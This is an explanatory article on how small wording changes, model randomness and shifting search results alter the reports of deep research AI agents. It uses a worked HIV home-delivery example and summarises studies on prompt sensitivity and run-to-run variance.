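# How small changes in a user's prompt alter the reports of long-running research agents

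## How a research agent turns a request into a report

A research agent is an AI system that takes a written request, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations, without a person choosing the steps. Vendors sell these systems as "deep research". Google launched one in late 2024 and OpenAI in February 2025, followed soon after by Perplexity and xAI (Java, Khandelwal et al., *Characterizing Deep Research*, 2025).

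An ordinary chatbot answers in seconds, directly from the prompt. A research agent first plans, searches and reads in a loop, and a typical run involves about 80 search queries, according to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*. The user may have typed only two sentences, from which the agent derives its plan and search queries. If the user changes a phrase, adds an opinion or forgets to name a country, the agent may search for different things, keep different pages and reach a different conclusion. All of these may also differ between runs of the same prompt, which makes the effect of wording hard to measure.

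Java and colleagues reserve the term "deep research" for questions that require both many separate pieces of information and real reasoning to find, process or combine them. As a rough threshold, they suggest 20 pieces of information and at least ten searches. They set the reasoning threshold at about ten minutes of work for an ideal human expert with a search engine. Their definition depends more on how widely the agent has to search before it can write anything than on the length of the report.

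### One request and three altered versions

Suppose a health ministry official wants to know what happened in 2020 when clinics became hard to reach and some HIV programmes delivered medicines to patients' homes. The table shows a request the official might write and three slightly different versions of it.

| Version | Text of the request |
|---|---|
| Original | "Write a report on home delivery of HIV medicines in sub-Saharan Africa during the COVID-19 pandemic. Which programmes offered it, and did their patients stay on treatment?" |
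| Paraphrase | "I need a report about programmes in sub-Saharan Africa that brought HIV medicines to patients' homes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Which programmes did this, and did the patients remain on treatment?" |
| Framed | "Home delivery of HIV medicines was clearly a success. Write a report on home delivery of HIV medicines in sub-Saharan Africa during the COVID-19 pandemic. Which programmes offered it, and did their patients stay on treatment?" |
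| Detail missing | "Write a report on home delivery of HIV medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Which programmes offered it, and did their patients stay on treatment?" |

A paraphrase asks for the same thing in other words. A competent human researcher would write much the same report from either wording, so systematic differences between an agent's reports on the two do not help the user, who is probably unaware of them.

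A user can frame the same question in a way that suggests an answer, an emphasis or a prior belief. The official's opinion that home delivery succeeded does not change which programmes existed or how many patients dropped out, so the report should reach the same conclusion with or without it. But the agent might look for success stories because of that opinion.

Without the region, the request is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the agent needs to know what the user wants. A different report can then be reasonable, because the agent has to guess the region even if it reads the request correctly. The agent might cover the whole world, or only the United States because most of the pages it finds are American. The official may notice the guess only after reading several pages about the wrong region.

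These categories overlap more than the table shows. The phrase "home delivery" appears in studies, so a paraphrase without it may retrieve different pages from a search engine, even though it means the same to a reader. The categories are still worth separating, partly because researchers have tested omitted details directly on research agents, whereas most experiments with paraphrases used other kinds of agent.

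### One run from start to finish

Some products show the user a research plan before the research begins. In ChatGPT the user can edit the plan, and the system may also ask clarifying questions, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Google offers developers a similar step, but it is off by default. In Google's example, a user asks for some research on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The agent returns a plan, the user asks for more on competing hardware and less on history, and the agent revises the plan before it starts searching. The official who forgot to name a region would notice the omission if the plan listed American pharmacy chains, and could fix it before the research began.

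OpenAI's research models do not include this step by default when developers use them through the API. OpenAI writes in its developer guide that the model "simply starts researching based on the input it receives".

Next the model breaks the request into sub-questions and writes its first search queries. OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* says the user supplies a high-level question and the model plans the parts on its own. The original HIV request divides into a question about which programmes existed and another about whether patients stayed on treatment. Its first search query might be "antiretroviral home delivery COVID-19 Africa retention" (antiretrovirals are the medicines that suppress HIV). For the paraphrase it might be "HIV medication brought to homes pandemic programmes Africa". The two queries will probably not return the same ten links, so the two runs will continue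 with different material.

The agent then opens some of the results and skips others. OpenAI records three kinds of web action: running a search, opening a page, and finding a passage within a page. As of May 2026, Google listed web search, a tool that reads and summarises pages, and code execution as the default tools for its *Gemini Deep Research Agent*. The agent may also leave out details from the pages it reads. For example, its summary of a trial in Uganda may include the share of patients who stayed on treatment but omit that half of them collected their medicines from a neighbour. Whether the agent considers the second fact worth keeping depends on how it interprets the question.

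The agent adjusts its search as it reads. If an early page mentions that a South African programme used pick-up points as well as couriers, the agent may start searching for pick-up points, or go back and narrow what it counts as home delivery. Java and colleagues represent the whole process as a graph without cycles. The nodes are the original question, the retrieved documents and the pieces of synthesised information, and the edges are actions, either issuing a search query or reasoning over a document. The graph ends in a list of claims with supporting sub-claims, from which the agent writes its report. They point out that in many tasks nobody could have written the useful search queries at the start, because those queries depend on the results of earlier ones.

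They also looked at how commercial products moved through such a graph in mid-2025. They gave the products 19 questions about identifying research datasets, collected the reasoning summaries that the products displayed, and used the language model GPT-4o to count branches (separate lines of enquiry) and backtracking (points where the agent revised its reasoning). They scored the answers with F1, a 0 to 1 measure that combines the share of an answer's claims that are correct with the share of all the correct claims that it contains. OpenAI's product branched and backtracked most and scored 0.55. Perplexity's consulted more than 40 sources on average, about twice as many as OpenAI's, but it backtracked little and scored 0.41. Google's tended to stop early and scored 0.35. The ranking is weak evidence about the products of late 2026, because these are old versions and a model did the counting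 from summaries. The differences in behaviour are more relevant here, because a phrase in the request has many chances to start a new line of enquiry when an agent branches freely, while an agent that stops early may never correct a poor first search.

The agent usually decides when to stop. Google lets its agent determine how much searching and reading a request needs, within a time limit. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of tool calls, meaning searches and other actions, and recommends this as the main way to limit cost and delay. Neither limit defines a sufficient answer. For the official's request, the agent has to judge whether four programmes are enough or whether to look for a fifth, based only on the request and any plan.

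Finally, the agent writes the report and attaches citations. The run also produces a trajectory, the ordered record of the agent's searches, the pages it read and its intermediate reasoning. OpenAI's API returns the search queries, page visits and summaries of the reasoning, and ChatGPT shows an activity history next to the finished report. A user who wonders why a report has nothing on Malawi can check whether the agent ever searched for Malawi.

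### Where the request is read once and where it stays in view

A language model produces each new step from its context, the text in front of it at that moment. In a simple research agent, the request stays at the top of the context for the whole run, and search queries, page contents and notes accumulate below it. The official's phrase "clearly a success" can therefore still influence the agent when it chooses its fortieth search query, decides whether a disappointing trial is relevant, and writes the conclusion.

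In its cost estimates, Google expects a typical run to use about 250,000 input tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), of which 50 to 70% are cached. Cached input is text that the system has already processed and can reuse at a discount, so much of the model's input at each step comes from earlier in the same run.

Other designs use the user's own words only once. In ChatGPT's process, as OpenAI describes it to developers, an intermediate model may rewrite the request in more detail, and the research model then receives only the rewritten version. If the rewrite drops "in sub-Saharan Africa", no later step can restore it, and if it tones down "clearly a success", the research model never receives the original phrase. Google's planning step instead keeps the original request, the plan and the user's corrections in the same conversation.

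According to OpenAI's *o3 deep research*, the model of that name has a context of 200,000 tokens. A run that opens dozens of long documents can exceed that limit. The agent then has to discard or condense older material, and it might keep the request verbatim or keep only a summary of it. How commercial products handle this mostly has to be inferred, since Java and colleagues found no public details of the products' architecture in 2025.

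### Three reasons why two reports differ

Suppose the official sends the original request on Monday and the paraphrase on Thursday. Monday's report describes a programme in Uganda and concludes that patients stayed on treatment. Thursday's report leaves Uganda out and calls the evidence mixed. The new wording may have led the agent to run different search queries, but it isn't necessarily why the reports differ.

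Randomness in the model could have had the same effect. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and usually draws one at random, so an identical request can produce a different first search query, which can lead to different pages and a different line of enquiry. Repeated runs of the same request differ measurably, even in their conclusions.

The web may also have changed between Monday and Thursday. A journal might have published a new trial, a ministry taken down a page, or a search engine reordered its results. Java and colleagues treat this as a basic obstacle to testing research agents, because a question's difficulty depends on which documents exist. If somebody publishes a review of home delivery programmes on Wednesday, a question that needed thirty searches on Monday may need only one on Thursday.

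Chance and changes to the web cause run-to-run variation, which is the difference between reports produced from an identical request. The wording effect is the difference that remains after accounting for this variation. The official could not separate the two by comparing a single pair of reports, and would need several reports for each wording. The runs for both wordings would need to be close together in time or, better, use a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web.

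All this assumes that the agent itself stays the same, but commercial agents change often. ChatGPT uses the latest models for deep research by default, although the user can pick an older one. If a report from March differs from one from November, the cause may be a change of model rather than a change in the prompt.

### How long a run takes and what it costs

The table shows what Google and OpenAI publish about their own products. The Google and ChatGPT entries date from October and November 2026, and the last two rows describe models that OpenAI had scheduled for retirement in July.

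| Product | Time per run | Price | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Deep Research | Most runs within 20 minutes | About $1 to $3 per run | 60 minutes |
| Google Deep Research Max | Not given separately | About $3 to $7 per run | 60 minutes |
| Deep research in ChatGPT | Longer than a search; no figure | Part of a subscription | Allowance depends on the plan |
| OpenAI API, o3-deep-research | Can take tens of minutes | $10 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, plus searches | Optional cap on tool calls |
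| OpenAI API, o4-mini-deep-research | Can take tens of minutes | $2 per million input tokens, $8 per million output tokens, plus searches | Optional cap on tool calls |

Google's prices are estimates because the agent determines how much work to do. The estimate for the Max version allows for up to 160 search queries and 900,000 input tokens.

OpenAI's API charges by usage. OpenAI's *o4 mini deep research* lists the smaller model's token prices, and its *Flagship models* lists an additional charge of $10 per thousand web searches. At OpenAI's prices, Google's typical run of 80 searches, 250,000 input tokens (60% of them cached) and 60,000 output tokens would cost about $4.60 with the larger model and about $1.55 with the smaller one. These figures only give the order of magnitude, since OpenAI's models may use different numbers of searches and tokens than Google's.

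ChatGPT limits the number of deep research runs each user gets. A counter shows how many remain, and fixed monthly allowances reset every 30 days from first use. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describes Pro subscriptions that cost $100, $200 or $500 a month and include deep research. The Decoder's *Deep research feature now available to free ChatGPT users* gives older figures for the allowances. In April 2025, free users had five runs a month with a lightweight model, while Pro users had 125 with the standard model and another 125 with the lightweight one.

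OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, but OpenAI's developer guide still listed both in August. By November, neither was among the upcoming shutdowns on OpenAI's schedule, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before it retires specialised models like these. Anyone who tunes a request to one of them may have to start again with its successor.

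To make a modest comparison of the four HIV requests, the official would need twelve runs, three for each request. On Google's standard agent, these would cost roughly $12 to $36 and, at 20 minutes each, take four hours if done one after another. The official would then have twelve long reports to read.

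## Wording effects in single model answers

Before anyone sold research agents, researchers had noticed that rewording the instructions could change a language model's test score. They use the term "prompt sensitivity" for how much a model's output changes when a prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning doesn't. Most of the evidence comes from short questions with known answers, which the model answers in one step without searching.

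### Large gaps from small changes

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts (capitalization, punctuation, spacing and numbering style), not the words. They tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each task, they drew ten layouts at random and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, though later papers usually quote the 76-point gap found for LLaMA-2-13B.

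In one task, the model had to classify the stereotype in a short passage. It answered 4% of the questions correctly when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 83% without them.

The gap between the best and worst layouts measures the extremes, and it grows as researchers try more layouts. With 320 layouts instead of ten, the largest gap was 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 56 points for GPT-3.5, though the median gap for GPT-3.5 was only 6.4 points. This larger search cost less than $10 per task on GPT-3.5. Ten dollars would buy three to ten runs of Google's standard research agent.

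Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of task instructions. For 25 tasks, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions, checked the results by hand, and kept about 200 paraphrases per task. For another 14 tasks, they used paraphrases written by people. In total, they evaluated about 6.5 million instances on 39 tasks with 20 models. Sixteen were open models with between 80 million and 15 billion parameters, and four were OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5, tested on a smaller scale because of the cost.

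Changing a single word in a prompt could change a model's score substantially. When an instruction to write a word without a certain letter used "lacks" instead of "excludes", Google's Flan-T5-large scored 28 points lower on average, while the larger Flan-T5-XL scored 46 points higher. GPT-3.5 succeeded 81% of the time when the instruction asked for a "word" without the letter, and 42% of the time when it asked for a "term".

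The paraphrases also changed how the models ranked, including which came first. Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models in the same order. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 for ten simple word tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 for fifteen harder reasoning tasks. On one of the reasoning tasks, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

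### Correct answers that a rigid scorer rejects

In both studies, a simple program scored the answers. Sclar and colleagues either compared the probabilities of the permitted answers or checked whether the response began with the expected text. Mizrahi and colleagues looked for an exact match on most tasks. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity reported in this literature came from such scoring rather than from the models themselves.

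Rewording a prompt can change a model's measured performance without changing its comprehension. Suppose a model reads a story and has to say how long the hero was away. The reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". An exact-match program marks this wrong. The program that Hua and colleagues used for questions about stories counts shared words, so it gives the answer 0.5 out of 1 because one of the two words matches. If a paraphrase of the prompt leads the model to write "50 years", the score rises to 1, although both answers are correct.

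Multiple-choice tests often take another shortcut, reading the model's next-token probabilities instead of having it write an answer. The test program compares the probabilities of the letters A to D and counts the most probable letter as the answer. If the model would have started its answer with "The correct option is", all four letters may have tiny probabilities, and their ranking can be a poor guide to the option it would have chosen.

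In Sclar and colleagues' data, the scoring method affected how often layout changed accuracy. A single small layout change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the scoring program matched the start of the response, but in only 11% when it compared probabilities.

To test their claim, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates (fixed wordings into which a program inserts the questions). Four were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team scored most of the responses twice, once with the usual programs and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the response, and checked whether the response matched the reference answer.

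The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With probability scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is mathematically impossible with so small a deviation over 12 templates; 1.7 points would fit.)

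The rankings became more stable too. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
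| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Results on MATH were stable even without a model judge, because the benchmark's scoring program recognises equivalent formulas. So the improvement comes from accepting the same answer in different forms, which can be done with or without a model.

The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, make the case less complete than it looks from the ARC-Challenge row. The four open models still changed rank often when the judge scored their answers. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes the three commercial models, which are probably strong enough to outrank the small ones under any template.

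The tests also included two older models. For one of them, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a close relative of the models in the 2023 study, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to about 2. Some of the early gaps were therefore probably scoring errors, but finding out how many would require rescoring the original responses.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

An average score over hundreds of questions can stay the same while individual answers change, which matters to someone who sends a research agent a single question. Suppose one prompt template leads to a correct answer on the first of two questions and a wrong answer on the second, and another template does the reverse. Both templates score 50%, but they lead to different answers on both questions.

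This problem appears in Hua and colleagues' human evaluation, in which three students judged the responses to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. Across the benchmarks, the 12 responses were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions. The share was 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. So on about half of the hard GPQA Diamond questions, at least one template changed whether the model was right. Random sampling can't be the reason, because the models always generated the most probable next token. Hua and colleagues interpret these numbers as evidence of stability, which is fair for comparing models but less reassuring for someone asking a single question.

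In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam, 2026), Sadrieh measured this more directly on four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, meaning a template helped with some examples and hurt with others. On two language-understanding tasks, the share exceeded 70%. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. General advice about phrasing is therefore of limited use, since a wording that worked for one question may fail on the next.

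Sadrieh also found that training can reduce the problem. A model that learns from several phrasings of an instruction receives conflicting corrections. A method that resolves those conflicts nearly halved the variance per example in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy.

Changes of layout can still have large effects. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) placed solved examples in the prompt and varied only the character between them, testing 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o had a gap of 46 points, scoring 79% with "@" and 33% with a question mark. Its average over all the characters was 69%, so the question mark was an outlier.

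Su and colleagues used a standard evaluation program, so rigid scoring may have inflated these gaps too, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. In a separate task, Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list, and its accuracy ranged from 0 to 95% depending on the separator. Replacing a space with a line break increased the model's attention to the correct entry by 25%. Adding a sentence that named the separator also raised average scores by between 1.5 and 28 points. This suggests that the models had partly failed to detect where one example ended and the next began. Users of research agents rarely write prompts of this kind, so the only practical lesson for them is to mark clearly where pasted material begins and ends.

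The healthcare evidence is weaker than Alkaeed (2026) suggests. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed warns that slight rephrasing can change clinical advice, and gives an example in which reordering the prompt changed a correct diagnosis of chronic lung disease to fluid on the lungs, but the measured drops are small. Across five older models and 100 exam questions, the share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% when medical terms were swapped for synonyms, and to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. Some of the swaps were not real synonyms. One replaced "auscultation", which is listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument, so a model that responded differently was reacting to a change of meaning.

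### Why a paraphrase can shift the next word

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why a model's output depends on wording, which scoring errors don't explain. It covers a single step, in which the model reads a prompt and assigns a probability to one possible next token.

Inside the model, each layer turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Two paraphrases produce two such lists, and Liu and Chu measure how far apart they lie. They also measure the gradient, which is how steeply the token's probability changes when the representation moves a little. Their core formula combines the two:

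$$|\Delta \log p| \le \|g\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

The left side is the change in the logarithm of the token's probability between the two paraphrases. On the right, $\|g\|$ is the size of the gradient and $\|\Delta h\|$ is the distance between the representations. The logarithm can't change by more than the product of these two. If the gradient's size were 0.01 and the distance 70, the logarithm could change by at most 0.7, so the probability could at most roughly double or halve.

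Liu and Chu found that the language models they tested moved paraphrases further apart during processing, even though paraphrases mean the same thing. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became smaller across the layers, but not by enough to offset this growth, so the upper limit on the change rose. An image classifier, by contrast, grouped pictures of the same kind together over most of its layers. When Liu and Chu forced the distance between paraphrases to 0 at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell, which is better evidence that the distance causes sensitivity than the correlation alone.

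They also found that, on open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the representation furthest, followed by stray spaces, punctuation and capitals, while swapping words for synonyms moved it least. In multiple-choice prompts, reordering words had more effect than replacing them. A typical paraphrase of a research request both reorders and replaces words, as the paraphrase of the HIV request does.

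The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual change may be far smaller. It is also an approximation that works best when the two representations are close together, but in the later layers they are not. Liu and Chu looked at one token at a time and tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial research agents. A change in one token's probability also need not change the substance of an answer. For example, "fifty" may become less likely because "50" has become more likely.

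### From short answers to reports

Long texts are harder to score than short answers, which usually have one reference to match. Two research reports can differ in every sentence and still agree in substance. One report on the HIV programmes might state that four in five patients were still on treatment after a year, and another that twelve-month retention was 80%. A program that counts shared words would find almost no overlap between these sentences.

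Similarity scores can also rate two texts as similar when their meanings are opposite. "Most patients stayed on treatment" and "Most patients did not stay on treatment" share nearly all their words. Alkaeed acknowledges that the scores in the healthcare study, which compare numerical representations of the texts, often miss this kind of negation.

A useful comparison of two reports therefore has to check whether they make the same claims, rely on the same sources and reach the same conclusion. A model can help, as it did for Hua and colleagues, but its judgements need checking too. In their study, the model agreed almost perfectly with human readers on multiple-choice answers, but noticeably less on short free-text answers about stories, where the readers also disagreed more among themselves. A report of several thousand words leaves far more room for such disagreement.

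## Why the same request gives different reports

If the health ministry official sends exactly the same request twice, the two reports will differ, probably by a lot. This run-to-run variation is the baseline for judging the effect of any change in wording.

### Ten runs of one request

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent one open-ended request about cybersecurity to Google's research agent ten times on April 27, 2026. The reports were similar in length, ranging from 4,837 to 6,152 words. The median report had 5,292 words and cited 79 different web addresses.

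To compare what the reports covered, they had one language model list the named entities in each, such as organisations, hacking groups, software products and attack techniques. Another model merged different names for the same thing. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity for all 45 pairs of reports:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of entities in two reports. The top of the fraction counts the entities that appear in both reports, and the bottom counts those that appear in at least one.

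The median for entities was 0.12. Since the median report named 162 entities, two typical reports shared about 35, roughly a fifth of each report's total. For citations, the median was just over 0.01, or one or two shared addresses out of 79.

Pykälä and Kaski also recorded which page each report cited for each entity. The typical pair of reports shared only four of 678 combinations of entity and page. So even when two reports named the same hacking group, they almost never cited the same page for it.

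Agreement between repeated reports was highest for geopolitical actors and hacking groups, and close to zero for security products, targeted software and attack techniques. This is probably because there are few well-known hacking groups but a very large number of products. If that is the reason, country names would recur more often than the names of local programmes in repeated reports on HIV medicines.

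Further runs kept adding new material. Pykälä and Kaski combined the ten reports one at a time, in 1,000 random orders, and counted the distinct entities after each addition. For most kinds of entity, the count was still rising almost linearly at the tenth report. It would have levelled off after a few reports if all the runs drew on one small pool. An official who had read ten reports on the HIV request might still find an unfamiliar programme in the eleventh.

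These figures describe one agent, one request and one field, and other requests may give quite different figures. Pykälä and Kaski could not tell whether the agent had read different pages each time or summarised the same pages differently. They counted two citations as the same only if the web addresses matched exactly, so two copies of one press release counted as different sources. They also didn't fully audit the models that extracted and merged the names. Mistakes by those models may have lowered the figure for entities, but the figure for citations doesn't depend on them.

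A simpler kind of system shows a similar pattern. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-written search answers on Reddit, reports that identical searches often retrieved substantially different sources, even when the answers used similar language.

As with short answers, a stable average score can hide this variation. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven research agents the topics of 72 published literature surveys and measured what share of the human experts' cited papers each agent found. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 21%. The share varied little over three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 3 points for any agent. But o3 found about 11 of 53 papers per survey on average, and a second run would get the same score whether it found the same 11 papers or a different 11.

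### Measuring disagreement with total variance

*Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, total variance, and applies it separately to a report's final answer, findings and citations. A finding is one minimal factual claim, such as "the programme in Uganda started in April 2020". A language model splits each report into findings and groups the ones that state the same fact.

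Each report then becomes a row of ones and zeros, with one position for every finding that appears in any of the reports. A one means that the report contains the finding. Zhai and colleagues scale every row to a length of 1, so that long reports don't dominate, and average the squared distances between the rows:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \|\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_j\|^2$$

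Here $n$ is the number of reports and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the scaled row for report $i$. The result is 0 if all the reports contain the same findings, and 1 if no two reports share any findings.

Suppose two reports on the HIV request contain four findings each and share two. Together they contain six different findings, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Their rows are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Each row has a length of √4 = 2, so scaling to unit length changes each 1 to 0.5. The scaled rows differ by 0.5 in four positions, so the squared distance between them is 4 × 0.5² = 1. For two reports, total variance is half the squared distance, or 0.5 in this case.

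When reports are equally long, total variance is the share of one report's findings that are missing from another. In the example, each report lacks half of the other's findings. Jaccard similarity makes the same overlap look smaller because it divides by the combined list of findings. For final answers, total variance is the share of pairs of runs that gave different answers.

### How variation builds up during a run

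Zhai and colleagues describe a run as a series of decisions. At each step the agent writes a search query, summarises what the search returns, and updates what it believes. They write the three decisions as random draws:

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\text{query}}(\cdot \mid q, b_t)$$

$$h_t \sim \pi_{\text{sum}}(\cdot \mid q, b_t, i_t)$$

$$b_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\text{update}}(\cdot \mid q, b_t, h_t, a_t)$$

The user's request is $q$, and the agent's knowledge at step $t$ is $b_t$, a list of the findings supported so far. The agent uses both to generate a search query, $a_t$. The search returns some text, $i_t$, which the agent condenses into a summary, $h_t$. The agent uses this summary to update its knowledge to $b_{t+1}$, then either searches again or stops.

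Variation after any step has two parts. Some of it is inherited, because the runs had already diverged before the step. The rest is new, because even runs with exactly the same knowledge can make different choices at this point:

$$\text{TV}(X_{t+1}) = \text{TV}\big(E[X_{t+1} \mid X_t]\big) + E\big[\text{TV}(X_{t+1} \mid X_t)\big]$$

$X_t$ is whatever the agent has collected by step $t$, such as its findings. The first term on the right is the inherited part, and the second is the new part.

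Suppose, for example, that in half of the runs the agent has already opened a page that mentions Malawi, and after the next step these runs have a 90% chance of including the Malawi programme. In the other half the chance is 10%. Overall, half of the runs include the programme, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Of this, 0.16 is inherited from the difference between the two groups, and the other 0.09 is new variance from chance within each group. Even if the agent made no further random choices, most of the disagreement about Malawi would remain.

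The new part divides further into contributions from the search query, the summary and the update. Nobody can calculate these exactly for a real agent, because that would require knowing every state the agent might reach and every result the search engine might return. Zhai and colleagues therefore estimated them by experiment.

### Randomness at the first step and at the third

The experiment varied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Zhai and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.5 or 1.0 for one kind of decision, either at one of the first three steps or at all three, and left it at 0 everywhere else. They ran the agent ten times under every condition on each of 20 questions with known answers.

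The agent was a simple loop built on a small open model, Qwen3-30B. It used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query, and all the runs took place within 50 hours. Nearly all the variation should therefore have come from the model.

The table shows total variance in the finished reports at a temperature of 1.0, averaged over the three kinds of decision.

| Random choices allowed at | Answers | Findings | Citations |
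|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Step 2 only | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Step 3 only | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Randomness at the first step alone caused almost as much disagreement as randomness at all three steps. Lowering the temperature helped only a little. At a temperature of 0.5, the variance of findings was 0.82 with randomness at step 1 and 0.60 with randomness at step 3. The number of findings per report also varied, averaging about 90 with a standard deviation of 25 to 39, depending on the condition.

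The update contributed most to the variation in findings. Averaged over all steps and both temperatures, the variance of findings was 0.81 when the update was random, 0.74 when the search query was, and 0.72 when the summary was. These differences are modest. The three decisions are also hard to separate in this agent because its reasoning during the update leads directly to its next search query.

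At a temperature of 0.5, randomness in the search queries led to nearly the same variance in the answers at step 1 (0.37) as at step 3 (0.36). Most of the difference in answer variance between early and late steps came from summaries and updates. An unlucky first search query may do less damage to the final answer than a misreading of the first results.

Zhai and colleagues report no control in which every decision was deterministic, so part of the variance at step 3 may have had another cause. Some questions may need only one or two searches, in which case randomness at the third step would have had no effect. The third step is also late only in a short run, and would be near the start of one of Google's typical runs, which are far longer.

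Variation did not clearly improve accuracy here, though it could be useful if it helped the agent explore. The share of correct answers ranged from 34% to 56% across the conditions and had no consistent relation to total variance.

### What the search engine adds

A small difference between two search queries can greatly change what the agent reads. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) changed one word in each of a set of queries written by an agent, by substituting a synonym, adding a keyword or deleting one. They then compared numerical representations of the search results before and after the change, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The similarity often dropped sharply, in many cases below 0.6. They used a local search engine, so the drop came from the changed word and not from updates to the live web.

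In one example, an agent was given the same question twice and chose different but sensible keywords each time. In one run, its first search turned up the word "plankton", and it found the answer with its second. In the other, the first search returned nothing useful, and the agent never found the answer.

Several agents also answered 3,197 short questions twice. An agent built on GPT-4o answered about 8% of the questions correctly in only one of the two runs. For agents built on the smaller Qwen2.5 models, the number of questions answered correctly only once was about equal to or greater than the number answered correctly both times. All of these models are now old, and answering a short question is much easier than writing a report.

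In another test, Fu and colleagues altered a word in the agent's first search query and counted the answers that changed from right to wrong. Their own agent, which they had trained to check search results against a stated goal, had noticeably fewer such changes than a comparable agent without that training. But it is hard to tell how many of these changes the altered word caused, because some answers would have changed on a rerun with the original query.

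Even an identical search query can return different results. In *DR Tulu*, a paper about an open research agent of that name, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) repeated search queries after a short interval and again after a week.

| | Short interval | One week |
|---|---|---|
| Same results among the top ten | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Same result in the same position | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Same first result | 88% | 77% |

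The way search engines store their indexes probably partly explains why results can differ over a short interval. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) describes how a large engine keeps several copies of the same part of its index on different machines and updates them at different times. Two identical queries sent moments apart may therefore reach different machines and get different results.

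Over longer periods, both the web pages and the search engine change. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) describes a test of search agents that used Tavily, a commercial search service that doesn't publish how it ranks pages or how often it refreshes them. The same query could return different passages, from different sites and in a different order, on different days. Two runs might therefore take different paths and need different numbers of searches, even when both succeeded. They could still reach the same answer because the questions in that test had fixed answers, whereas the HIV request has no single correct report.

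Changing the order of search results may affect a report less than changing which results appear. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, placed misleading documents at the front of the search results, at the back, or spread throughout. In each case, between 64% and 67% of reports adopted the false conclusion. If this holds for other material, most of the variation from the search engine comes from the two to four results in ten that are replaced, rather than from the reordering of the rest.

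### Why a temperature of 0 does not solve the problem

Randomness in the model causes a lot of variation, but setting the temperature to 0 everywhere did not reduce it when Zhai and colleagues used a model through a provider's API instead of running one themselves. Two runs gave different answers 70% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 62% of the time at a temperature of 1. The variance of findings was 0.83 at both temperatures.

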